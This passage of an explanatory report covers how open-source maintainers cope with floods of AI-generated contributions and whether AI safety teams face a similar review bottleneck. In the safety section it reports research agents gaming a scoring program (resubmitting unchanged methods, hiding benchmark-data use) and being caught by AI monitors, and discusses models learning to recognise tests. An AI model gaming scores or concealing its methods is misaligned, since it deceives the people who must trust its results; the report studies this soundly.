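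More settings followed. In June, GitHub (2026) extended the collaborators-only option to issues. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) lists the dates of the later changes.

| Date in 2026 | What maintainers can do | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off pull requests | Also hides the existing ones |
| 13 February | Let only collaborators open pull requests | Others can still read and comment |
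| 17 June | Cap the number each outsider has open at once | Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | Outsiders lose the usual way to report a fault |
| 28 October | Exempt people from the cap automatically | By account age or number of merged pull requests |

A project that turns off pull requests loses the good ones along with the bad. The flooded maintainer in the earlier example would still gain slightly. With the original 16 submissions a week, however, she merges eight and has time to write one change herself, so turning off pull requests would cut her output from nine changes to five.

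A cap on pull requests is milder, and makes contributors choose which changes most deserve review. The evidence in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* consists of statements from three maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the cap has made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose the statements and published them a day after the launch, without any before-and-after counts.

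In a rough check against the slop that Raskin and colleagues collected, even a limit of one pull request per person would have stopped only 156 of the 454 flagged pull requests at Transformers, about a third, and 35 of the 291 at Click. GitHub's cap would probably have stopped fewer, because it counts only open pull requests and maintainers closed the typical one within six hours, after which its author could send another. A cap better suits Homebrew, where enthusiastic users had been sending many nearly identical changes. As GitHub acknowledges, a cap does nothing about someone who sends one pull request to each of hundreds of projects.

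Chiang mainly objects that limits on strangers reduce volume without solving the problem of trust. The malicious releases of xz and the Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that people already trusted. GitHub's exemption for people with enough merged pull requests would have covered Jia Tan, but it might not cover a student with a month-old account. Wolf concedes that restrictions can hit well-meaning first-time contributors hardest.

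GitHub also has mixed interests, since its owner, Microsoft, promotes the AI tools that add to the load, as heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* points out. The maintainers of the programming language Zig complained that GitHub's Copilot turned users' simple bug reports into long texts containing false information. They moved the project to another hosting site, Codeberg, where they expected fewer violations of their ban on AI.

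### AI bans and disclosure rules

Projects can also write rules about AI, but *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found them in only 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories.

| Policy | Repositories | Share of the 118 | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows AI | 92 | 78% | 9.2% |
| Discourages or bans AI | 26 | 22% | 2.6% |
| Asks contributors to disclose AI use | 60 | 51% | 6.0% |
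| Requires a person to oversee the contribution | 88 | 74% | 8.8% |

Hora and Robbes searched contribution guides and files with a few standard names, so they missed rules kept elsewhere. They also counted Electron among the projects that require disclosure, although Electron only encourages it. The real share with a strict rule is therefore probably below 51%. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks AI policies, listed 22 projects with bans on 11 November 2026. Nine days later, Chiang counted 24 among 221 listed projects.

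*To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined why 67 projects had adopted rules on AI contributions. Fourteen mainly excluded AI work, 40 admitted it on special conditions, and 13 applied the same quality rules however a contributor had written the code. The projects that set conditions often banned some uses too, such as fully generated pull requests, so about 30 of the 67 excluded at least some AI work. The researchers picked projects for having rules, so these numbers don't show how common each approach is in open source generally.

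Several of the strictest bans have little to do with workload. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines AI-generated code because its copyright status is unsettled. The desktop system COSMIC, however, gives review work as the main reason for its ban. It first required disclosure and later banned AI-generated code, comments and descriptions, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests*. Meilisearch, a search engine, bans AI content only in external contributions, so under the rule as written its own developers can still use it.

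A ban on AI-generated code relies on honesty. COSMIC's contributors, for example, confirm in a form that they haven't used AI, but someone who ignores the other rules can ignore this one too. The ban still helps a maintainer who recognises generated code, since she can close the pull request by pointing to the rule instead of arguing about the design. But she loses careful contributors who use AI well, and she may wrongly accuse a beginner of using it.

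Disclosure rules help reviewers decide how closely to read a change. Many use vague terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" AI use, which two honest contributors could interpret differently. Raskin and colleagues found that few contributors whose pull requests were flagged had disclosed AI use at the outset. Some projects may not have asked, but careless contributors are presumably the least likely to volunteer it, so the extra scrutiny may fall mostly on those who need it least.

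Neither study measured whether any of these rules reduced the load. Yang and colleagues studied public texts and state that they did not test whether the rules worked or whether maintainers enforced them. A proper test would track projects before and after they adopt a rule and compare them with similar projects that don't adopt it.

### Making newcomers find a sponsor

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built a tool called Vouch that admits only contributors a trusted maintainer has endorsed. It can filter submissions without anyone reading the code. But a newcomer has to become known first, which favours people with contacts, and maintainers have to spend time getting to know strangers. A patient attacker can also earn an endorsement.

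Archestra, a start-up that had attracted contributors with cash bounties, blocked issues, pull requests and comments from anyone who hadn't completed a five-step onboarding process. It called this a "nuclear option". Once set up, such a process takes little of the maintainers' time, but it also blocks users who only want to report a bug.

### Automatic checks

Automated tests take time to write and maintain, but running them on each submission takes little of anyone's time. Maintainers rarely cited a failed build in the data from Raskin and colleagues, but these data understate how much slop tests catch, because maintainers have less reason to flag a change that the tests have already stopped.

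Tests are least effective against changes that look complete. Yang and colleagues quote Metasploit's developers, who received AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Some projects therefore ask contributors for evidence. Kornia, an image-processing library, asks for a copy of the test results from the contributor's own machine. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, requires every vulnerability report to include a working demonstration. But AI can now produce or invent both kinds of evidence, as curl's reports showed.

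*Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,194 GitHub projects that had adopted bots to comment on pull requests. The bots were simpler than today's AI reviewers. After adopting them, projects merged more pull requests a month and rejected fewer, and people discussed pull requests less. Less discussion may mean reviewers saved time, but it may also mean they taught newcomers less.

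### AI reviewers

The 26% saving in review time from the Linux Foundation's survey is the maintainers' own estimate. If they are right, the flooded maintainer could review 27 submissions a week instead of 20 and merge between five and six changes instead of four, but 13 submissions a week would still go unread.

People can misjudge such savings badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The experiment covered development work and used early-2025 tools, and METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time. The result doesn't show that AI slows reviewers in late 2026, but it is a good reason not to treat the 26% as a measured time saving.

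*Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of an AI reviewer on company software at the appliance maker Beko. Developers resolved about 74% of its comments, so many were apparently worth acting on. But the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to more than eight. That time includes waiting, so reviewers may have worked no longer than before, and the code may have improved. An open-source project might do worse if the contributor leaves before the comments arrive.

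The greater danger is that maintainers approve code that nobody understands. If an agent writes a change, its owner forwards it unread, and a maintainer merges it based on an AI summary, no person knows why the code works. The truck-factor formula would still count the contributor who created a file as knowing it. A model reviewing code may also miss mistakes that it would have made itself. When the code breaks two years later, a maintainer has to figure out how it works from scratch, which uses up some of the time saved on review.

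Most AI policies try to prevent this by making a person responsible for the code. For example, the project behind uv, a Python package manager, accepts AI-assisted work only if someone who understands the work is involved. Such a rule helps only if somebody checks that the person understands the work, which again takes a maintainer's time.

Restrictions on outside contributors don't solve this problem, because maintainers can submit huge changes too. A member of the committee that leads Node.js submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, a programming agent. Reading them carefully once would take almost 48 hours, assuming a rate of 400 lines an hour. More than 80 developers backed a petition to ban such contributions.

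### What money buys

Money can increase the hours maintainers spend on a project if it lets them give up other paid work. Most donations are far too small for that. The average recipient of GitHub Sponsors money has received about $200 a year, which would buy four hours of work a year at $50 an hour.

Studies of donations have found small effects at best. Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *How to Not Get Rich*, found 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations, often to pay for engineering work, but no clear evidence that donations affected project activity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Who, What, Why and How?*, studied 8,028 maintainers in the Sponsors programme and found only a slight, short-lived rise in activity. Neither result shows that a salary would fail, because few of these people received anything like one. A donation might also keep someone from quitting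 without raising activity.

Some psychologists argue that pay can displace the enjoyment that made people volunteer. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with data on about 100,000 GitHub users. Developers who joined GitHub Sponsors became more productive after the programme began. But those who then received money, whatever the amount, created fewer new projects and did less community work, though their coding did not decline. If review behaves like other community work, small payments could reduce the reviewing that an overloaded project needs.

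An older study, *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers* (Roberts, Hann and Slaughter, 2006), followed contributors to Apache projects and found no sign that pay or other outside rewards reduced intrinsic motivation. Paid contributors did more than average. Many of them had employers, however, and a regular wage differs from a tip of a few dollars a month. Pay seems likely to help most when it is large enough to free up working time and explicitly covers review.

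Companies can pay maintainers, but they also change who takes part. *Inflow and Retention in OSS Communities with Commercial Involvement* (Zhou, Mockus and colleagues, 2016) compared three projects that built the same kind of server software. Heavy involvement by a company that kept full control was associated with better retention and fewer newcomers from outside. Where the company shared control, more outsiders joined as its involvement grew. Because the study covered only three projects, other differences between them could explain these results.

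Public money doesn't automatically go to review either. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) estimates that a French rule favouring open source in government purchasing led to as many as 600,000 extra contributions a year from France. These probably benefited users a great deal, but someone had to review them. A government that wants to relieve maintainers should pay for review and upkeep directly, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency does for some projects.

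### Why new reviewers take longer

A maintainer who already knows the code can use a grant to do more review within a week, provided she can cut back her other work. Hiring someone new to the project takes longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that she teaches a recruit for three hours a week for six months, and he then reviews for five hours a week. She will have spent 78 hours before he starts, and he will need almost 16 weeks to make up for them. The project is worse off for nearly ten months, and if he leaves after six months, it recovers none of that time. These figures are probably optimistic, since learning to integrate changes can take several years.

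Projects that are desperate for help find it hardest to wait, so they may promote someone to maintainer too soon, as the xz attack showed. It is safer to start newcomers on work that needs no special access, such as reproducing bugs, finding duplicate reports or commenting on other people's changes. Chiang argues that outsiders should share this work and get credit for it. Wolf says that GitHub still counts mainly code as contribution, and wants to make triage and documentation more visible. Maintainers can also learn from this work whom they could trust later.

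### What developers say they would adopt

For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they were responding to AI submissions and identified 11 strategies. They then surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, who rated how likely they were to adopt each strategy in their own projects. The researchers assigned the effort ratings in the table themselves, based on the interviews.

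| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Make automatic checks stricter | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
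| Flag risky submissions by account age, size or timing | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code, or instead of it | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Widen triage by rotating roles and involving the community | High | 34% |

Average support falls from 69% for the low-effort strategies to 41% for the high-effort ones. The last strategy, the only one that directly adds people to the work, had the least support. Respondents may have thought it a good idea but had nobody to ask, since it needs volunteers with time and expertise. AI reviewers divided respondents most clearly, with 39% saying they were unlikely or very unlikely to use them. One interviewee said that language models "are very poor at detecting other LLMs".

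The survey measured willingness to adopt these strategies, not their results, so the 73% for stricter checks is not evidence that such checks work better than wider triage. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and by writing to people at the 294 popular repositories they had studied. Not all respondents were maintainers, so some may have supported rules that others would have to enforce.

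### Closing the door on future maintainers

Afroz and colleagues use the term "rigidity trap" for what happens when easy defences against slop make a project lose its future maintainers. People take years to become maintainers, so a project can look stable long after it has stopped gaining new ones. The trap is plausible, and reviewing many contributions can be worthwhile even if few contributors become maintainers, but nobody has yet observed a project losing its future maintainers this way. The study's repository data end in 2025, before GitHub introduced its new settings.

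The risk of losing newcomers also depends on how a project limits submissions. Requiring tests to pass doesn't exclude anyone for being new, though newcomers may need help passing them. Closing suspicious submissions unread is riskier, because a rough first attempt can look like slop. A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators can still find helpful users through its issues, unless it closes those too. Even a project that stays open may lose newcomers if nobody answers them.

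Afroz and colleagues suggest asking contributors to prove their engagement before a maintainer reviews the code, for example by explaining why the change is needed, how it works and which alternatives failed. Websites limit floods of automated requests in a similar way, by making the sender do a little work for each one. AI can write explanations too, but the researchers expect the discussion during review to be harder to fake than a single answer.

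Even an imperfect filter could help the flooded maintainer. If she spends a minute reading each of the 40 explanations and can then dismiss half of the 32 bad submissions, she has time to review about 19 of the remaining 24 and would merge about six changes a week instead of four. If the questions also put off two of the eight good contributors, she would still merge about five, but one of those two might have become a maintainer.

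## Whether AI safety teams face the same limit

Many AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now use AI agents in their research. An agent can run an experiment and write it up within hours, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe the result. In an AI laboratory or institute, the safety team judges which safety findings and methods are sound enough to act on. This is roughly what maintainers do for code, so safety teams could run out of review capacity in the same way.

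### What reaches a safety team

Much of an AI safety team's work concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team may receive experimental results, proposals for training or monitoring a model, reports on how a model behaved in tests, and papers from outside the team.

Suppose an agent reports a training method that makes a model lie less. A reviewer has to check that the code matches the description and that the test questions didn't leak into the training data. She also has to work out whether the model became more honest or only learned to recognise this kind of test, and whether the method would work on a much larger model. A program can help check the code and the data, as automated tests do for a pull request, but the other two questions depend mostly on judgement.

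Researchers who know the topic usually make these judgements, and the laboratory's leaders decide what to do about them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The closest evidence on whether these people can keep up comes from a software company, two experiments with research agents, and the laboratories' own accounts.

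### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that growth had causes other than AI. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

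Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests, whatever their cause. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by changing what counted as a review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
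| Only a person's approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. This fits the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

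The company therefore seems to have been close to its limit for careful review, but it kept merging more code because it let AI tools and quick approvals replace careful reading. Review attention limits a project's output only while the project requires a qualified person to judge each change, and an organisation in a hurry can drop that requirement.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss slower damage. They also consider the company close to a best case because it gave developers unlimited AI tools and had many new codebases.

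The stable share of reversed changes is less reassuring for a safety team than for software developers. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices it was wrong, which may take only days if a button stops working. A mistaken conclusion that a model is safe could go unnoticed until a situation arises that nobody tested.

### Research that comes with a score

Automatic checks could help a safety team much more than they help most maintainers if a score reliably separated good methods from bad ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) on ten alignment failures that already had tests. The failures included deception, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

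For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the model, and the agents used its score to choose their next attempt.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

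closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but gained nothing on the third scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. For each failure, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers contributed ideas, the best agent method did better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was lopsided. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea that they could not test or revise, while the agents' result was the best of about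 150 scored attempts.

The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Reviewing all 1,601 runs at an hour each would have taken one person 40 weeks of full-time work. Instead, every agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any result, and AI monitors compared the paper with the code. The researchers excluded about 38 runs (2.4%) for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and others had hidden their use of benchmark data. The monitor that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have had some of the same blind spots.

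People still had to choose the failures and validate the benchmarks. This work mattered because methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't carry over to new tests. With good benchmarks, reviewers can spend their time on the test instead of on each method, but a flaw in the test would then affect every method that passed it.

### Research without a score

Many research questions have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it has seen. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for its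 own running costs and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reasonable first ideas, dropped them after small tests, and then presented weak negative results as findings. When reviews criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

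Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the study gives some idea of the effort needed to review such work, since each review took days and required experts on the exact question. One grader, Viet Nguyen, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the paper he graded. Like convincing slop, a competent-looking paper with nothing useful in it can take longer to reject than an obviously bad one.

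AI reviewers helped less than it might seem. The agents' reviewing assistant never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the faults the experts later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the assistant. Before relying on such a tool, a safety team would need to know that it also recommends accepting good work.

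### What the laboratories report

Two laboratories have published figures about their own use of AI. Both sell the models they describe, and nobody outside has checked the figures.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described human code review as "a new bottleneck". Its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. It reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue.

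An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website for users. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would have missed most of them too.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, or almost 25 hours of agent work for each person's eight-hour day. If checking an hour of agent work took ten minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, checking all of it would take about half of that day. Nobody needs to read some of the agents' work, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

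These figures cover code and research in general, not the work of safety teams. The same is true of *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which measured human review in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. From early 2024 onwards, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, though weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for this group in early 2024, so part of the difference probably predates the agents.

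### How the two settings differ

Safety teams and maintainers both review work that now takes little effort to produce, but they differ in ways that affect how serious a shortage of reviewers would be.

| | Open-source maintainers | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls what arrives | Mostly strangers, although projects can now restrict them | Mostly the laboratory, which decides how many agents to run |
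| Pay | About half of surveyed maintainers earn nothing from it | Usually a salary or a grant |
| People able to judge | Often one person per project | Few, and fewer for conceptual questions |
| Whether a test can settle quality | Partly | Largely for some measurable failures, hardly at all for conceptual questions |
| Whether an error can be reversed | Usually, with a new release | Often, but perhaps not after releasing a dangerous system |
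| What happens if work waits | Users wait, and vulnerabilities stay open | Other AI development may continue without the finding |

A safety team's biggest advantage is its control over what it has to review. A laboratory that can't keep up with its agents' results can run fewer agents, whereas a maintainer can't make strangers submit less. A safety team can also ignore most outside papers without offending anyone who depends on it. But it can't safely ignore a report that its model is dangerous, much as curl's team can't ignore a real vulnerability.

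Pay also makes it easier to add reviewers, but only up to a point. An employer can move people from other work to review, as the software company did when it increased its reviewers by half. A laboratory can't do this as easily for alignment, a young field with few experts. The researchers who contributed ideas to the study by Chen and colleagues counted as experienced with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. As in open source, recruits also need training from people who are already short of time.

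A safety team gains less by waiting when the rest of the laboratory keeps working. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the number of processors allotted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. The restrictions may well have made Astra safer to work on, but they didn't reduce total computing much. A similar delay might therefore give a safety team little time to catch up if the other models also produce results for it to review.

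None of these sources measures safety researchers' hours, burnout or turnover, so the comparison with maintainers rests on review load alone. Anthropic quotes an employee who feels on good days that "nothing I do matters" because AI does everything better. This sounds like the sense of ineffectiveness in the definition of burnout, but a quotation the company selected can't show how common the feeling is, and the employee may not work on safety.

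### Is judging research easier than doing it?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave five reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, including that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research, as in many other fields. He repeated this in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a reason to expect that AI could take over parts of alignment research. If he is right, people could supervise AI systems even when they could not have done the research themselves.

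Leike accepted in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that the claim has exceptions. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he maintained that the claim holds for academic research, including alignment research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the answer depends on the kind of research, and he describes three. In "number-go-up" work, people mainly ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and experts have a good record of settling such questions over time. Conceptual research can't rely on experiments or formal proofs, so people have to judge it largely by thinking about it. He cites philosophy and predictions about the future as examples, and progress in both has been much less clear.

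He is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research because much of it resembles normal science. But individual judgements can be unreliable even there. Kirgis and colleagues report that two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A safety team that must decide this month can't always wait for a field to correct its mistakes.

Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith adds that when people judge a colleague's work, they usually know something about the colleague, including whether she was honestly trying to get the right answer. They know less about an AI's aims, so they have to rely more on the work itself. Maintainers have a similar problem now that AI use hides what a newcomer understands.

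There are some ways around this. Researchers can test an AI's reliability on many problems with known answers, which they could hardly do with a human colleague. They can also split a hard judgement into smaller ones, or have AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that such methods are always enough. A large group of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them. But he notes that the first goal is only to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be considerably easier than evaluating superhuman research.

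*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some important alignment tasks are so hard to supervise that research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A laboratory would then be wrongly confident that it had solved a problem. This could happen even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The experiments don't settle the dispute. The original authors rejected the two agent papers with high confidence, which suggests that recognising bad research is easier than producing good research. But their judgement drew on months of work on the same questions, and neither paper tested whether they would accept a convincing mistake. The experiments also provide little evidence about much more capable models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet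 really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

Even if Leike is right that people can judge the work, a team can still run out of time, because the reviewing load also depends on how much work there is. Suppose a project takes a researcher 400 hours and a careful review takes 16. Reviewing is then 25 times faster, so one full-time reviewer can keep up with 25 researchers. If agents do the work of 100 researchers, the team needs four full-time reviewers.

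### One team, two kinds of work

The load formula ρ = λs / H shows how differently kinds of research use a team's time. If a safety team has ten people who each have ten hours a week for review, H is 100. In one case, agents propose training methods, a program scores them, and people spend three hours on each of the 20 with the highest scores. In the other, the team receives conceptual arguments, such as an argument that a monitoring method would still work on much more capable models. Two reviewers spend five hours each on every argument, for a total of ten hours.

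| Work | Arrives per week | People read | Hours each | Load (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored methods | 500 | 20 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Scored methods, doubled | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Conceptual arguments | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Conceptual arguments, doubled | 16 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |

The number of scored methods can double without adding work for reviewers, because the program processes them all and sends only 20 for review. Herbert Simon thought this sort of filter worth having. The team also has 40 hours a week left to improve the benchmarks.

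But a low review load doesn't mean the team's conclusions are right. If 2.4% of the 500 methods involved cheating, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, that would be 12 methods. A random sample of 20 would usually contain one or none of them. But cheating is meant to raise the score, so the 20 top-scoring methods could contain several. The reviewers must therefore spend part of their three hours finding out why a method scored so well.

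Doubling the conceptual work from eight arguments a week to sixteen exceeds the team's limit of ten reviews a week. The backlog grows by six arguments a week and passes 300 within a year. If a quarter of the arguments are sound, the team now finds an average of 2.5 sound ones a week instead of two, although four arrive. Unlike the flooded maintainer, the team still gains slightly, because the extra arguments are as good as the old ones.

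The team could clear the queue by spending five hours on each argument instead of ten. Suppose reviewers accept every sound argument they review, but also accept 5% of the unsound ones after ten hours and 20% after five. About one in eight accepted arguments is unsound with ten-hour reviews. Five-hour reviews let the team accept all four sound arguments each week, but it also accepts 2.4 unsound ones, which raises the unsound share to three in eight.

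A maintainer might reasonably choose the faster reviews, since she can usually repair a bad change later. A safety team may not be able to tolerate as many errors if its conclusions help decide whether to release a powerful system. Carlsmith similarly argues that a laboratory can repeat an ordinary training run ruined by an error, but might not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe.

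### What runs out first

The case for expecting the same limit as in open source is strongest where agents already do most of the work except the judging. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Suppose review takes up 10% of a research project, and AI makes the other 90% ten times faster. The project then takes 19% of its original time, and review accounts for more than half of that. Without faster review, the project could never become more than ten times faster, even if the rest took no time.

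This reasoning applies to whichever part is slowest, which could be computing power rather than review. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may become more important as others diminish. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since counting began in January 2025, but the company's available computing power had also grown.

Testing the methods in the study by Chen and colleagues took little computing because the target models were small. Larger models can need a separate test. In an earlier project that Anthropic describes, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the results of weak supervision and training on correct answers, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23%. The agents' work cost roughly $18,000 in computing, but the result didn't transfer cleanly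 to the company's full-scale models. If a full-scale test occupied the available processors for a week, a team could run about 50 a year, however many reviewers it had.

AI safety teams could also run out of good ideas before they run out of reviewers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent, and experts were willing to spend days on their papers. More reviewers or more computing would hardly have helped, because the agents had committed to poor approaches early on. In the load model, the share of good submissions is then close to zero, so extra review yields almost nothing.

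Ideas seem to be less scarce when results can be scored. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Anthropic reports mixed results for less structured work. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and a model judged that Anthropic's best AI suggested a better next step in 64% of them. When the researcher's choice had already been good, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

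A shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily give a safety team more time. If the team can run only one full-scale test a week, somebody has to choose it from all the proposals, and a bad choice wastes the week. The team then has to judge proposals as well as finished results. Only a shortage of proposals would clearly reduce its workload, and agents make that unlikely.

A laboratory could tell which limit it has reached by comparing the number of finished results waiting to be read with the number of approved experiments waiting for processors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives these numbers in its account.
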